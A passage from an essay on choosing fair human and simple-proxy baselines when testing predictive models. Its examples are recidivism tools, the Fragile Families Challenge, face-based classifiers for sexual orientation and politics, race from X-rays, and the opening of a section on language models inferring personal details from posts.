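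The workers got feedback, but the formula also learned from known outcomes, and from far more of them. To predict reoffending for the same 1,000 defendants, researchers can train a regression on the other 6,214, while a worker had seen at most 49 outcomes before the last question. The comparison therefore favoured the formula as a test of what the seven facts can predict. Holsinger and colleagues' complaint about feedback is stronger if the question is whether courts should replace COMPAS with human judgement, because judges get no such feedback.

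Goel and three colleagues tested some of these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 Mechanical Turk workers and randomly chose which workers would receive feedback. Of the four sets of cases they used, two came from the Broward County data. One used any rearrest as the outcome, and the other used rearrest for a violent crime. The remaining two sets came from users of the LSI-R, an older risk assessment tool that the designers of COMPAS drew on. The first of these covered 311 people under correctional supervision, 29% of whom were rearrested. The second covered 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison.

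The two Broward sets contain the same 1,000 defendants, so the main difference between them is how common the outcome is.

| Method | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "no" | 52% | 89% |
| Workers without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Workers with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |

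The figures in the middle column replicate the original result and suggest that feedback contributed little to it, since workers who received none did only 2 points worse. The figure for workers with feedback covers only their last ten answers, when any learning from the feedback was complete.

For violent crime, feedback raised workers' accuracy from 60% to 83%. The researchers had repeatedly told all the workers how rare rearrest for violence was, but those without feedback still predicted it far too often. They got 400 of every 1,000 judgements wrong. Only about 110 of every 1,000 judgements concerned people who were rearrested for violence, so at least 290 of the errors must have been false alarms. Feedback led workers to answer "no" more often, but they were still less accurate than someone who always answers "no", who would score about 89%.

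COMPAS and the regression did no better than that constant guess. Their 6-point lead over the workers with feedback therefore shows only that their predictions are well adjusted to the base rate, not that their predictions distinguish people who will become violent from those who won't. An evaluator could adjust the workers' answers to the base rate too, by counting only their highest risk estimates as "yes".

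Ranking avoids this problem, but the tools also ranked better than people did, for a different reason. In the two LSI-R sets, some workers saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as employment, drinking and companions. Workers with the short descriptions ranked about as well as a regression on the same facts. The longer descriptions improved the regression's rankings but barely improved the workers' rankings.

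A probation service that can supervise only half the people on its list would cover about 50 of every 100 who will return to prison if it chose at random. Among the 1,954 people on probation, the half that workers with the longer descriptions considered riskiest included 58 of every 100. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74, and according to the regression, 80. The figures were closer together among the 311 people under supervision, at 57 for the workers, 62 for the LSI-R and 66 for the regression. That group included only about 90 reoffenders, so the difference between the workers and the LSI-R could be chance.

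The longer descriptions appeared to barely improve even the regression's accuracy. Very few people in these datasets had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer was nearly always "no", regardless of the extra facts. If the researchers had reported only accuracy, they would have missed the formulas' clearest advantage.

The experiment leaves some of the objections untested. All ten extra facts were relevant to reoffending, so the experiment does not show how workers would cope with the irrelevant material in a real case file. The researchers also kept the bonus for accuracy, so we do not know how much the workers' performance depended on it.

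Farid replied in Scientific American that judges and probation officers build up years of knowledge about defendants, so workers with feedback may resemble them more than workers without it. But judges often do not find out what became of the people they released, which weakens this argument. Dressel replied that tools that are 65% to 70% accurate are not good enough for decisions about someone's liberty, even if people do worse. Comparing the tools with people cannot settle whether they are good enough, because that depends on what courts do with the scores and what happens when the scores are wrong.

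Bansak also argued that, because courts use COMPAS to obtain a level of risk, a fair comparison should look at the quality of the probabilities. He treated the share of the 20 workers who answered "yes" as the crowd's probability for each defendant and tested its *calibration*. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% risk reoffend. The crowd's probabilities were poorly calibrated, with too many near 0 and 100%. A regression and a set of decision trees, both trained on the same seven facts, were much better calibrated. They also had better *Brier scores*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not.

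Some of the crowd's overconfidence comes from asking a yes-or-no question. If all 20 workers think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 answer "yes" and the vote share is 100%, even though each worker could be perfectly calibrated. Bansak's analysis is therefore good evidence against using vote shares as probabilities, but weaker evidence that untrained people cannot judge risk.

### How to run a comparison with people

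These experiments suggest how to set up a human baseline for other inferences, such as guessing a stranger's age or home town from their posts.

Recruitment depends on whose ability the evaluator wants to measure. Online workers are a reasonable stand-in for a curious member of the public, but not for a probation officer or a private investigator. Dressel and Farid assumed that their workers had little experience of criminal justice, which they could have checked with a question or two. Evaluators also need to decide in advance whom to exclude. Goel's team put two attention checks among the questions and dropped the 29% of workers who failed either. Excluding them makes sense if the baseline represents someone who is trying, but it probably raises the human score, so evaluators should report it.

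The information participants see matters as much as who they are. Choosing the seven most useful facts about a defendant is a large part of making the prediction, and Dawes thought it was the part experts do best. If a model receives a complete file and people receive a summary, whoever wrote the summary has done some of the participants' work. A test of a model that reads raw forum posts should give people the raw posts too. The evaluator can give a second group a summary to measure how much the selection helps.

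Feedback trains participants, and its effects are easiest to interpret when the evaluator treats it as training. Holsinger and colleagues suggest testing people on new cases, without feedback, after they have finished learning. A study could give each participant 40 practice cases with answers and then score the next 50. A second group without practice would represent people who have never learned whether their guesses were right.

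Participants should know the base rate, since the model usually has it from its training data or prompt. Telling them the rate is not enough, as the results for violent crime show. Practice cases help if they have the same base rate as the test. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helps, because the evaluator can then measure how well people rank the cases even if they overestimate every risk.

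Paying people for accuracy makes sense whenever the baseline represents someone with a reason to try hard, such as a fraudster or a stalker. But a bonus for passing 65% accuracy gives no reason for further effort to someone who is sure to pass or sure to fail. Goel's team instead paid workers up to $5 based on a version of the Brier score, in which each answer earns 1 − (*Y* − *p*)² points, where *p* is the probability the worker reports and *Y* is 1 if the police arrested the person again and 0 if not. This rewards workers for reporting what they believe, since a worker who believes the chance is 70% can expect 0.79 points for reporting 70% but only 0.70 for reporting 100%. Workers earned an average of about $25 an hour.

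The evaluator should report individual and pooled scores separately and say how many people each pooled answer combines. The individual score is the right comparison for a stalker, who has only one opinion to rely on. A company could get the pooled score by paying 20 people per profile, at 20 times the cost. Pooling also affects AUC. Dressel and Farid calculated AUC from the votes of the whole crowd, while Goel's team calculated it for each worker and took the average, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

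*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers many of the same points. Under it, a developer who uses a human baseline reports how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models. For predictions about people, a report should also include whether participants received feedback and knew the base rate. A reader told only that "humans scored 60%" on violent crime would not know that other workers from the same website scored 83%.

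### The Fragile Families Challenge

A model might predict much better with thousands of facts, collected over many years, than with seven facts or the answers to 137 questions. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this with data from a study in which researchers had repeatedly interviewed several thousand American families since the birth of a child. The organizers released the data up to the child's ninth year, with thousands of variables per family, and asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family faced eviction, whether the child's main carer lost a job, and whether that carer took part in job training.

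The organizers withheld the answers for some families so no team could tune its model on them. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams took part, using very different methods. Some built on sociological theory, while others started with as many variables as possible.

The baseline was a regression on four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a close proxy, measured at age 9. For grades at 15, for example, the fourth variable was school performance at 9. The organizers measured success by R², which is 0 for a method that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better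 than the four-variable regression.

Accuracy would have been as misleading here as it was for Finley's tornado forecasts. Only 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction, so always predicting no eviction would be right about 94% of the time.

A contest like this is stronger evidence than one research group's failure to beat a baseline, since a single group may have chosen a poor method. Here 160 teams tried, and all had an incentive to find a better one. The contest used only one dataset, but the survey study in the previous section suggests that the result was not peculiar to these six outcomes. In that study, complex models barely improved on a single feature for most of several hundred life outcomes.

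*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock et al., 2024) uses interviews with 40 families from the same study to investigate why the predictions were so poor. It divides prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* would remain even if a model had learned everything it could from the recorded variables. It arises because some causes, such as a death in the family at age 12, happened after the researchers collected the data, and because the survey missed others or measured them badly. *Learning error* arises when the model fails to extract information that the variables do contain, perhaps because there are too few similar families to learn from.

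A better model or data on more families can reduce learning error, but irreducible error falls only if researchers record something new about each person or predict less far ahead. When a complex model is only as accurate as a simple one, we can't tell from that result alone whether both have reached the irreducible error or both have failed to learn a pattern in the data.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* reports models that are significantly more accurate than the version of RisCanvi that Catalan prisons use. Someone who had tested only RisCanvi against a simple formula and found a tie might have concluded that reoffending in Catalonia could not be predicted any better.

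### Language models and reoffending

A language model might improve such predictions by applying general knowledge about crime to the usual table of facts, or by reading material that does not fit in a table.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tests whether a language model's general knowledge helps predict reoffending. The researchers had the model assess defendants from the standard facts in an existing dataset. They then entered its scores into a regression with those facts and the predictions of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The language model's scores did not help to explain who reoffended. The design is sound because it measures what the language model adds to the simple method, not only which scores higher. But the dataset was poorly suited to finding an effect. None of its facts predicted reoffending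 well, not even the defendant's record, which usually does, so knowing that people with long records generally reoffend more often would not have helped.

In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), several language-model agents act out a debate in a juvenile court, then predict from a table of social and economic facts whether a young adult offender will be arrested again within three years. Such a system needs at least two baselines. A regression on the same table would test whether language models are useful for the task, and a single prompt to the same model would test whether the debate improves the predictions.

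Adding new information produced a more encouraging result. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses written messages people exchanged in correctional facilities. BERT, a small language model, turned the text into 768 numbers, and a regression selected the useful ones. In the women's unit, AUC was 23% higher than for a regression that used only facts known before the women arrived. If that is a relative increase, an AUC of 60%, for example, would rise to about 74%. That would be a much larger gain than any of the 160 teams found by applying more complex methods to the Fragile Families survey.

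The regression without the messages is the right baseline for showing that the messages contain information the other facts lack, but it cannot show that a language model is needed to extract it. The regression kept only between 11 and 29 of the numbers and background facts, so the useful signal may be fairly simple. Comparing the language model with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same messages, and with a count of the messages each woman sent and received, would show whether a simpler method is enough.

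## Traits inferred from faces and medical images

Dressel and Farid could build a two-variable formula because their data already listed age and prior convictions. A photograph has no such list of variables, so to test a face-reading model against a simple proxy, an evaluator first has to identify what the photograph shows besides the face, such as makeup, glasses, lighting or camera angle. Some critics of these models have asked people simple questions about how they present themselves. Others have degraded the pictures and checked how much a model could still predict.

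### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

The best-known case is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. They took 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public profiles on a dating website and used what the users said about themselves as the ground truth for sexual orientation. They converted each face into a long list of numbers with VGGFace, a neural network that other researchers had built to recognize the same person in different photographs. They then trained two logistic regressions on these numbers, one for men and one for women, to separate gay from straight users.

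The scores below are AUCs. Each is the share of pairs of one gay and one straight person in which the method correctly told which was which. The scores come from the summary in *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis that repeated the work with new photographs.

| Method | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 81% | 71% |
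| Classifier, five photographs per person | 91% | 83% |
| Face shape only, five photographs per person | 85% | 70% |
| Outline of the face only | 75% | 63% |

News reports favoured the 91% figure, but the human judges saw single photographs, so the fair comparison is with the classifier's accuracy on single photographs, which was 81% for men and 71% for women. The classifier was still much more accurate than the human judges, though it had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled faces.

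These results support the claims that the photographs contain information about sexual orientation and that the classifier extracted more of it than people did. Wang and Kosinski also claimed that the shape of the face carries some of this information. In *Author Note*, an online reply to their critics, they write that gay men in the sample tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They consider these differences consistent with, but not proof of, prenatal hormone theory, which traces sexual orientation to hormones in the womb that also affect the face. Testing the claim about face shape requires a baseline that has no information about that shape.

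Kosinski and Wang's 91% is the share of pairs classified correctly, and a constant guess would score 50% on pairs. Some critics proposed the constant guess as a baseline but scored it on individuals. About 7% of people are gay, so always answering "straight" would be right about 93% of the time. Kosinski and Wang concede the point and reply that accuracy is a poor measure for rare traits, but they concede too much, because the 91% and the 93% measure different things. They also compare their score with the 85% accuracy of mammograms, which isn't a baseline because a mammogram cannot detect sexual orientation.

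### Seven yes/no questions

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell tested whether differences in grooming and lifestyle could explain the result. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked on machine learning at Google, and Todorov was a psychologist at Princeton. They surveyed 8,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, asking about their gender and sexual orientation and then 77 yes/no questions, including "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?"

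Given one lesbian and one straight woman, their simplest rule is to guess that the one wearing eyeshadow is straight, or to flip a coin if both or neither wear it. This is right for 63% of pairs. For any yes/no feature, a rule of this kind has an accuracy of 50% plus half the difference in how common the feature is in the two groups, so eyeshadow was about 26 percentage points more common among the straight women.

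The same arithmetic shows why a striking difference can be nearly useless for prediction. Five of the 253 lesbians in the survey (about 2%) were over six feet tall, compared with 0.5% of the straight women. Given pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based on that fourfold difference would identify the lesbian less than 51% of the time. Guessing that the taller woman is the lesbian would be right 51% of the time.

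Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then added six questions to the one about eyeshadow. These asked about makeup in general, coloured lipstick, long hair, short hair, working outdoors, and whether the woman liked how she looked in glasses. A linear classifier using all seven answers was right for 70% of pairs, compared with 71% for Wang and Kosinski's classifier with one photograph.

These two figures are close partly by luck. Each test used a random 30% of the survey, which would include only about 76 lesbians, and the score varied by about 3 points between random splits. If the researchers chose the seven questions after looking at all the answers, the 70% is also slightly too high.

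More seriously, the survey and the photographs describe different people and contain different information. A photograph doesn't show whether someone works outdoors, except perhaps through a tan, and a woman who sometimes wears eyeshadow may not be wearing it in her profile picture. The survey could therefore be a stronger or weaker baseline than the same seven facts read from the photographs. A better test would collect photographs and answers from the same women, fit a regression to the answers, and check whether adding the face classifier's score improves its predictions.

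The reply also gives no figure for men, although Wang and Kosinski's classifier did best on men. Leuner's photographs allow a rough estimate. In his sample, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, so a rule based on facial hair would be right for about 57% of pairs. Glasses would not help, because 20% of each group wore them. More questions would presumably raise the score, but there is no reason to assume it would reach the classifier's 81%. The survey is a good response to the 71% result for women but a much weaker one to the results for men.

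### Is it the face or the camera?

Grooming cannot easily explain why Wang and Kosinski's classifier worked when it had only the shape of the face. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that camera angle might explain it. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, all features that Wang and Kosinski associated with straight men. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, the average faces in the photographs would differ as the study reports, even if people's real faces did not.

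Kosinski and Wang reply that a network built to recognize people across photographs concentrates on features that stay the same, but VGGFace's output also records expression and pose. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained simple classifiers on that output. One distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time, and another identified the faces turned to the right with no errors in 576 images.

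Kosinski and Wang also tested their classifier on Facebook photographs and got similar accuracy, so the result wasn't peculiar to one dating website. But people choose their Facebook pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an earlier study that better separated the effect of the face from the effect of choosing the picture. Participants could identify gay men about 58% of the time from pictures on social media, but only 52% of the time from pictures that the men's friends had posted.

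The two sides disagree about how well people perform. Kosinski and Wang say their judges did no better than people in earlier studies who looked at standardized laboratory photographs, and infer that the dating photographs were not unusually revealing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people did no better than chance under standardized conditions. Leuner's literature review includes one experiment in which people beat chance with dating photographs and another in which they did not. An evaluator who takes a human baseline from the literature can therefore make a classifier look more or less impressive by choosing a different study. Wang and Kosinski avoided this problem by testing people on the same photographs as the classifier.

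### Blurring and masking the photograph

Leuner downloaded new photographs from three dating websites, this time without limiting them to white Americans, and kept 20,910 after rejecting unsuitable ones by hand. He trained one classifier on VGGFace's description of the whole face and another on distances between points marking the eyes, nose, mouth, eyebrows and outline. For a baseline, he shrank each picture to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which leaves 75 numbers (the red, green and blue values of each square). Another version averaged the whole picture into a single colour.

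| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole face | 68% | 77% |
| Distances between points on the face | 62% | 72% |
| 25 coloured squares | 63% | 72% |
| One colour | Barely above chance | Barely above chance |

The 25 coloured squares did as well as the shape of the face. By Ellington and colleagues' measure of baseline strength, the squares recovered 72% of the whole-face classifier's advantage over chance for men and 81% for women. Nobody could recognize a face from so few squares, so most of the classifier's advantage did not require fine detail.

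The experiment does not show that the shape of the face is irrelevant. Equal scores can come from different information, as with COMPAS and the workers' majority vote. The whole-face classifier did better than either, but it also had access to much other information. The squares may retain some information about shape, because a wide jaw fills more of the lower corners of the picture than a narrow one. The single colour retains none, and its score fell almost to chance.

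The distances contain no colour or makeup, but a smile or a tilted camera changes them. The ranking of the features gives another reason to doubt a biological explanation. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in Wang and Kosinski's data but among the worst in Leuner's, where the eyes were best and men's noses had no predictive value. A fixed biological difference should produce a more stable pattern, although the two samples also differed in age and ethnicity.

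Leuner also tested some proxies. When he balanced the sample so that half the gay men and half the straight men had facial hair, the score for men was 67%, almost the same as before. Balancing the sample for glasses gave the same result. Those two features are therefore not necessary for the prediction, but it could still rely on others that he did not balance.

His test of head position is less convincing than it looks. He found only weak correlations between sexual orientation and head angle, the largest being 0.16 for sideways tilt in men. But if the angles follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 is enough to pick correctly in about 59% of pairs, and his whole-face classifier scored only 68% for men. A sideways tilt barely changes the distances between points on a face, so it cannot explain the score for face shape, but it might contribute to the score for the whole face. The simplest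 check would have been a baseline trained on the three head angles and scored like the other classifiers.

In a third test, he gave the classifiers six photographs of Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors, who had each posed once in a stereotypically straight style and once in a stereotypically gay one. Every classifier gave the same label to both photographs of each person. This proves little, because the test included only three people and a classifier that gave every photograph the same label would also have passed.

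A larger problem is that the gay and straight users' photographs came mostly from different websites. All the straight users came from one general dating website. It had too few gay users, so Leuner added a website for gay men and another for gay women, which supplied about 90% of the gay men's photographs he downloaded and 93% of the gay women's. Websites compress pictures differently and attract people who take them differently. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing the website, perhaps even from 25 coloured squares. Leuner mentions compression as a possible explanation. He could have tested it by training and scoring a classifier only on the general website, where gay and straight users had uploaded their pictures in the same way.

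Leuner also seems to have split the photographs at random without keeping each person's pictures together. Some people had several, so a network designed to recognize faces may have been tested on people it was trained on. *CHiPS* avoided this kind of leak.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, used another set of dating photographs and masked more and more of each picture. A classifier still did significantly better than chance when only a thin border of background remained. It was also possible to beat chance with just three numbers, the brightness of the red, green and blue in the picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men, and gay users were more likely to wear glasses.

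The border is the cleanest of these baselines because it contains almost nothing of the face. Its better-than-chance score shows that some of the information lies in how or where people take their pictures. The size of that score matters more than its statistical significance. With thousands of photographs, a classifier that is right for 52% of pairs can pass a significance test, but a proxy that weak could not account for a score of 81%.

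Training a new classifier on pictures with some of their content removed, as Leuner did, measures how much information remains in them. Testing a classifier on such pictures after training it on complete ones measures how much it relied on the missing content, although it may also fail because the pictures differ from those it was trained on. Kosinski and Wang defend their study with heat maps in which their classifier responded to the face and ignored the background. This is compatible with Dawei Wang's result, because the background can contain information that a classifier does not use when it has the whole face.

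The original data are also in dispute. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* presents a reanalysis that an anonymous psychologist sent to Gelman, a statistician, who had not checked it himself. The reanalysis reshuffled the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared, repeated their procedure for selecting a balanced sample, and found AUCs below 57%. Before sharing the data, the researchers had removed some variables and added noise to protect the users, though they said this should change the results only minimally. For now, the best evidence that dating photographs reveal sexual orientation comes from the later studies, which used other photographs. Those studies also give the most reason to doubt that the shape of the face is responsible.

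### Political orientation from a million profiles

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) applied a similar method to Facebook and dating-website profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. The classifier correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs, compared with 55% for people and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire.

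Both baselines are weaker than they appear. Kosinski derived the 55% from a review of earlier studies in which people judged different photographs, so the 17-point gap may partly reflect differences between the photographs as well as between people and algorithms. He also cites accuracies of 64% for algorithms and 57% for people on personality, which again come from separate studies.

The questionnaire result comes from the same Facebook users as the 73% photograph result. But the regression used five scores that summarize the 100 answers, one for each major personality trait, while the face classifier had 2,048 numbers per person. Kosinski also removed two items about voting because he needed them for the ground truth. A fairer test of what a questionnaire reveals would enter the remaining answers separately.

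The way the study selected people probably made the task easier for every method. It left out about half of the dating website's users because they described themselves as centrist, said they didn't know, or gave another answer that was neither liberal nor conservative. It counted a Facebook user as liberal or conservative only if the profile and two answers about voting all agreed. Someone trying to infer the politics of a randomly chosen stranger would also have to account for people in the middle.

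The most important proxies are demographic. The paper lists each group's make-up, so the rule for yes/no features gives a rough baseline. Among the Facebook users, 73% of conservatives and 55% of liberals were white, so guessing that a white person is the conservative would be right for 59% of pairs. Among the American dating website users, 40% of conservatives and 28% of liberals were men, so guessing that a man is the conservative would be right for 56% of pairs.

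Kosinski controlled for these proxies by scoring the classifier only on pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Its accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on average, to between 65% and 71% depending on the sample. This is a sound way to test whether a model adds anything to known proxies, and it needs no extra training. However, it controls only for what the labels capture. Software had estimated most users' ethnicity in four broad categories, and it agreed with a human assistant on 88% of the pictures that both had labelled.

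Kosinski then tried features that a person could name. On the Facebook pictures, head direction gave 58%, facial expression 57%, and facial hair and glasses 51% to 52%. All of them together gave 59%, so most of the classifier's advantage over chance remained unexplained. He acknowledges that better measurements of more such features might explain all of it. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* notes that no study of political orientation had yet used heat maps to confirm that the classifier was using the face itself.

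### Standardized photographs

Photographing everyone in the same way removes many proxies. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people this way in a laboratory. The participants put on black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, removed their makeup with face wipes, pulled back their hair and, if necessary, shaved their facial hair. They sat upright, looked straight at the camera and relaxed their faces.

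The study measured political orientation on a scale, so it reports correlations instead of AUCs. The last column converts them to AUCs using the method by which the paper equates an AUC of 72% with a correlation of .38.

| Method | Correlation | Approximate AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age, gender and ethnicity | .23 | 63% |
| Face | .21 | 62% |
| Face, after removing age, gender and ethnicity from the scale | .22 | 62% |
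| Face together with age, gender and ethnicity | .31 | 68% |

A form asking for age, gender and ethnicity therefore predicted political orientation as well as the face did. Of the three, only gender clearly mattered, with women more liberal. The form might do better in the general population, because most of the participants were students of about the same age, and the researchers recorded ethnicity only as Caucasian or not. But the face did add information, since the two together predicted significantly better than the form alone.

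Adding the face to the form reduced the average error only slightly, from .973 to .950, on a scale where always predicting the mean gives 1. Kosinski and colleagues compare the .22 with the correlation between job interviews and later job success, which is about .20. Like the mammogram comparison, this one indicates the size of an effect but not whether a simpler method could predict politics.

Among the 436 participants whom all three assistants had labelled Caucasian, a simple measurement, the height of the lower face divided by the distance between the pupils, had a correlation of .11 with political orientation, half that of the algorithm. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. Adding this measurement to the algorithm's prediction did not improve it, so the algorithm was probably already using the same difference.

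*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* argues that camera angle is again a confound, though a subtler one. It notes that the regions the algorithm relied on most, such as the eyebrows, nostrils and edge of the jaw, are those whose proportions change most when someone tilts their head forward. Kosinski and colleagues give a slightly different list, which includes the eyebrows, the bridge of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and they saw no obvious difference in head position between the average liberal and conservative faces. A tilt too small to notice could still produce a correlation of .22. Adding the measured angle to the regression with age and gender would test this directly.

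The study's abstract also reports that human raters achieved .21, almost the same as the algorithm. That figure should be interpreted with caution. The raters were 1,026 Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged about five faces. The researchers averaged the ratings for each face and calculated the accuracy with 1 to 15 raters per face.

| Raters per face | Faces with enough ratings | Correlation |
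| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 591 | .02 |
| 5 | 549 | .05 |
| 8 | 375 | .10 |
| 11 | 145 | .21 |
| 12 | 94 | .16 |
| 13 | 59 | .02 |

A single rater did no better than chance, with a correlation of .02. The correlation of .21 for 11 pooled ratings is the highest of 15 results and is based on 145 faces, with a 95% confidence interval from .05 to .36. Pooling alone cannot explain the increase, because averaging 11 people whose errors are unrelated multiplies their correlation with the truth by at most the square root of 11 (about 3.3), which would raise .02 to about .07. The rest of the increase probably comes from which faces happened to receive 11 ratings.

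The workers may also have done worse than attentive people would. They tended to agree with every statement about a face or disagree with every one, so their answers to "tends to vote for liberal political candidates" and "tends to vote for conservative political candidates" were almost unrelated, when they should have been close to opposites. The researchers dropped workers who got the gender of two or more faces wrong, but this does not catch people who look at the picture and then click through the questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an attentive person can read politics from a face, and it gives little support to the claim that people match the algorithm.

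The strongest evidence that the result did not depend on one laboratory's room and camera is a test on 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. An algorithm trained only on the standardized laboratory photographs predicted the politicians' parties from their official portraits, with a correlation of .13, or an AUC of about 57%. It worked for smiling and unsmiling faces and for men and women separately, but the predictions were far too weak to reveal much about any one politician.

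### Race from X-rays

In the cases so far, a simple baseline recovered much of the model's advantage or at least identified a plausible proxy. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) looked for such proxies but found none strong enough to explain their models' performance. They trained standard image-recognition networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the AUCs were between 91% and 99%, even when the test images came from a different hospital system than the training images.

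The researchers listed differences between groups of patients that might show up in an image and trained separate models on those facts alone.

| Information | AUC without the image | AUC with the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body mass index | 55% | 98% |
| Breast density | 54% | 81% |
| Breast density and age | 61% | 81% |
| Diagnoses, in the two datasets tested | 61% and 57% | 97% and 98% |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 64% to 65% | Above 95% |

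The strongest combination recovered no more than a third of the networks' advantage over chance. XGBoost did no better with these facts than logistic regression, so a poor choice of simple method probably doesn't explain the gap. The networks also worked about equally well within groups of patients of similar body mass, and on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, for whom differences in diagnosis cannot have helped.

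One result fits less well. A network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in every racial group had an AUC of only 75%. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it, so the network may have had too few images to learn from. Or disease may matter more than the diagnostic labels suggest, since an X-ray can show signs of illness that nobody recorded. Training another network on an unbalanced sample of the same size would distinguish these explanations.

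Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images. AUC stayed above 95% at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. Predictions from the average brightness of different tissues had an AUC of exactly 50%, which is no better than chance. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They even worked on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays.

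These tests resemble Leuner's but had a different result. In his, predictions from 25 coloured squares were nearly as accurate as those from the whole photograph, which suggested that crude differences in colour and lighting were responsible. With the X-rays, no single part, scale or level of brightness accounted for the performance, and information about race seemed to be present almost everywhere in the image. A proxy that affects the whole image, perhaps the way hospitals take and process X-rays, could produce this pattern.

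If a hospital used one machine mainly for Black patients and another mainly for White patients, a network could learn to recognize the machine, just as Leuner's classifier could have learned to recognize the website. The researchers therefore trained networks on images from a single machine and a single hospital, and the networks still predicted race well. They also note that in two of the datasets, staff imaged all patients in the same places with the same procedures. But performance fell when they tested photographs of X-rays instead of the original digital files, so at least some of the signal depends on how the image is captured.

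Even with one machine, staff can change the exposure, the distance or the patient's position, and they may do so more often for patients who are too ill to stand. The study lacks a baseline model that predicts race from only the machine's settings and the patient's position. A score of 60% would mean that these factors explain little, like the other proxies on the list, while a score of 90% would change the interpretation of the whole study.

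The paper's abstract states that the networks' ability "is not due to proxies". Its discussion says that the researchers could not identify any image feature that explained the performance, and that a combination of features might be partly responsible. The evidence supports the discussion's more careful claim, because a baseline that fails rules out only the proxy it uses, as that proxy was measured. A better measurement of the same proxy, or a proxy that nobody tested, could still explain the performance.

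The human comparison is also less certain than the rest. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and the paper treats this as common knowledge rather than testing it. Asking radiologists to guess, with some practice cases and feedback, would show whether people cannot do what the networks do or have never had a reason to try.

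## Personal details inferred from text by language models

When someone infers a fact about a stranger from their posts, an evaluator can usually identify the words that led to the inference, then mask them, search for them with a script or show them to another reader. This is much harder to do with a face or an X-ray. Tests of language models seldom take full advantage of it. Many follow the design that Staab and colleagues introduced in 2023, and some also borrow the wording of its prompt. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts that prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert investigator in a guessing game and asks for its top three guesses about each attribute.

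GPT-4 did best of the nine models in the original study. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%.

| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess right | Lowest possible constant guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 50% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | No fixed options |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 25% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | No fixed options |
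| Age, within five years | 120 | 78.3% | No fixed options |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | No fixed options |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 17% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 20% |

The last column follows from the number of options in the prompt. For example, with four options for relationship status, the most common one must apply to at least a quarter of the people.

The overall figure depends on the mix of attributes. Sex, the easiest to infer, makes up 26% of the labels. If each attribute counted equally, GPT-4 would score 81%. The income figure is based on 25 correct answers out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%.

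### An answer key written by guessers

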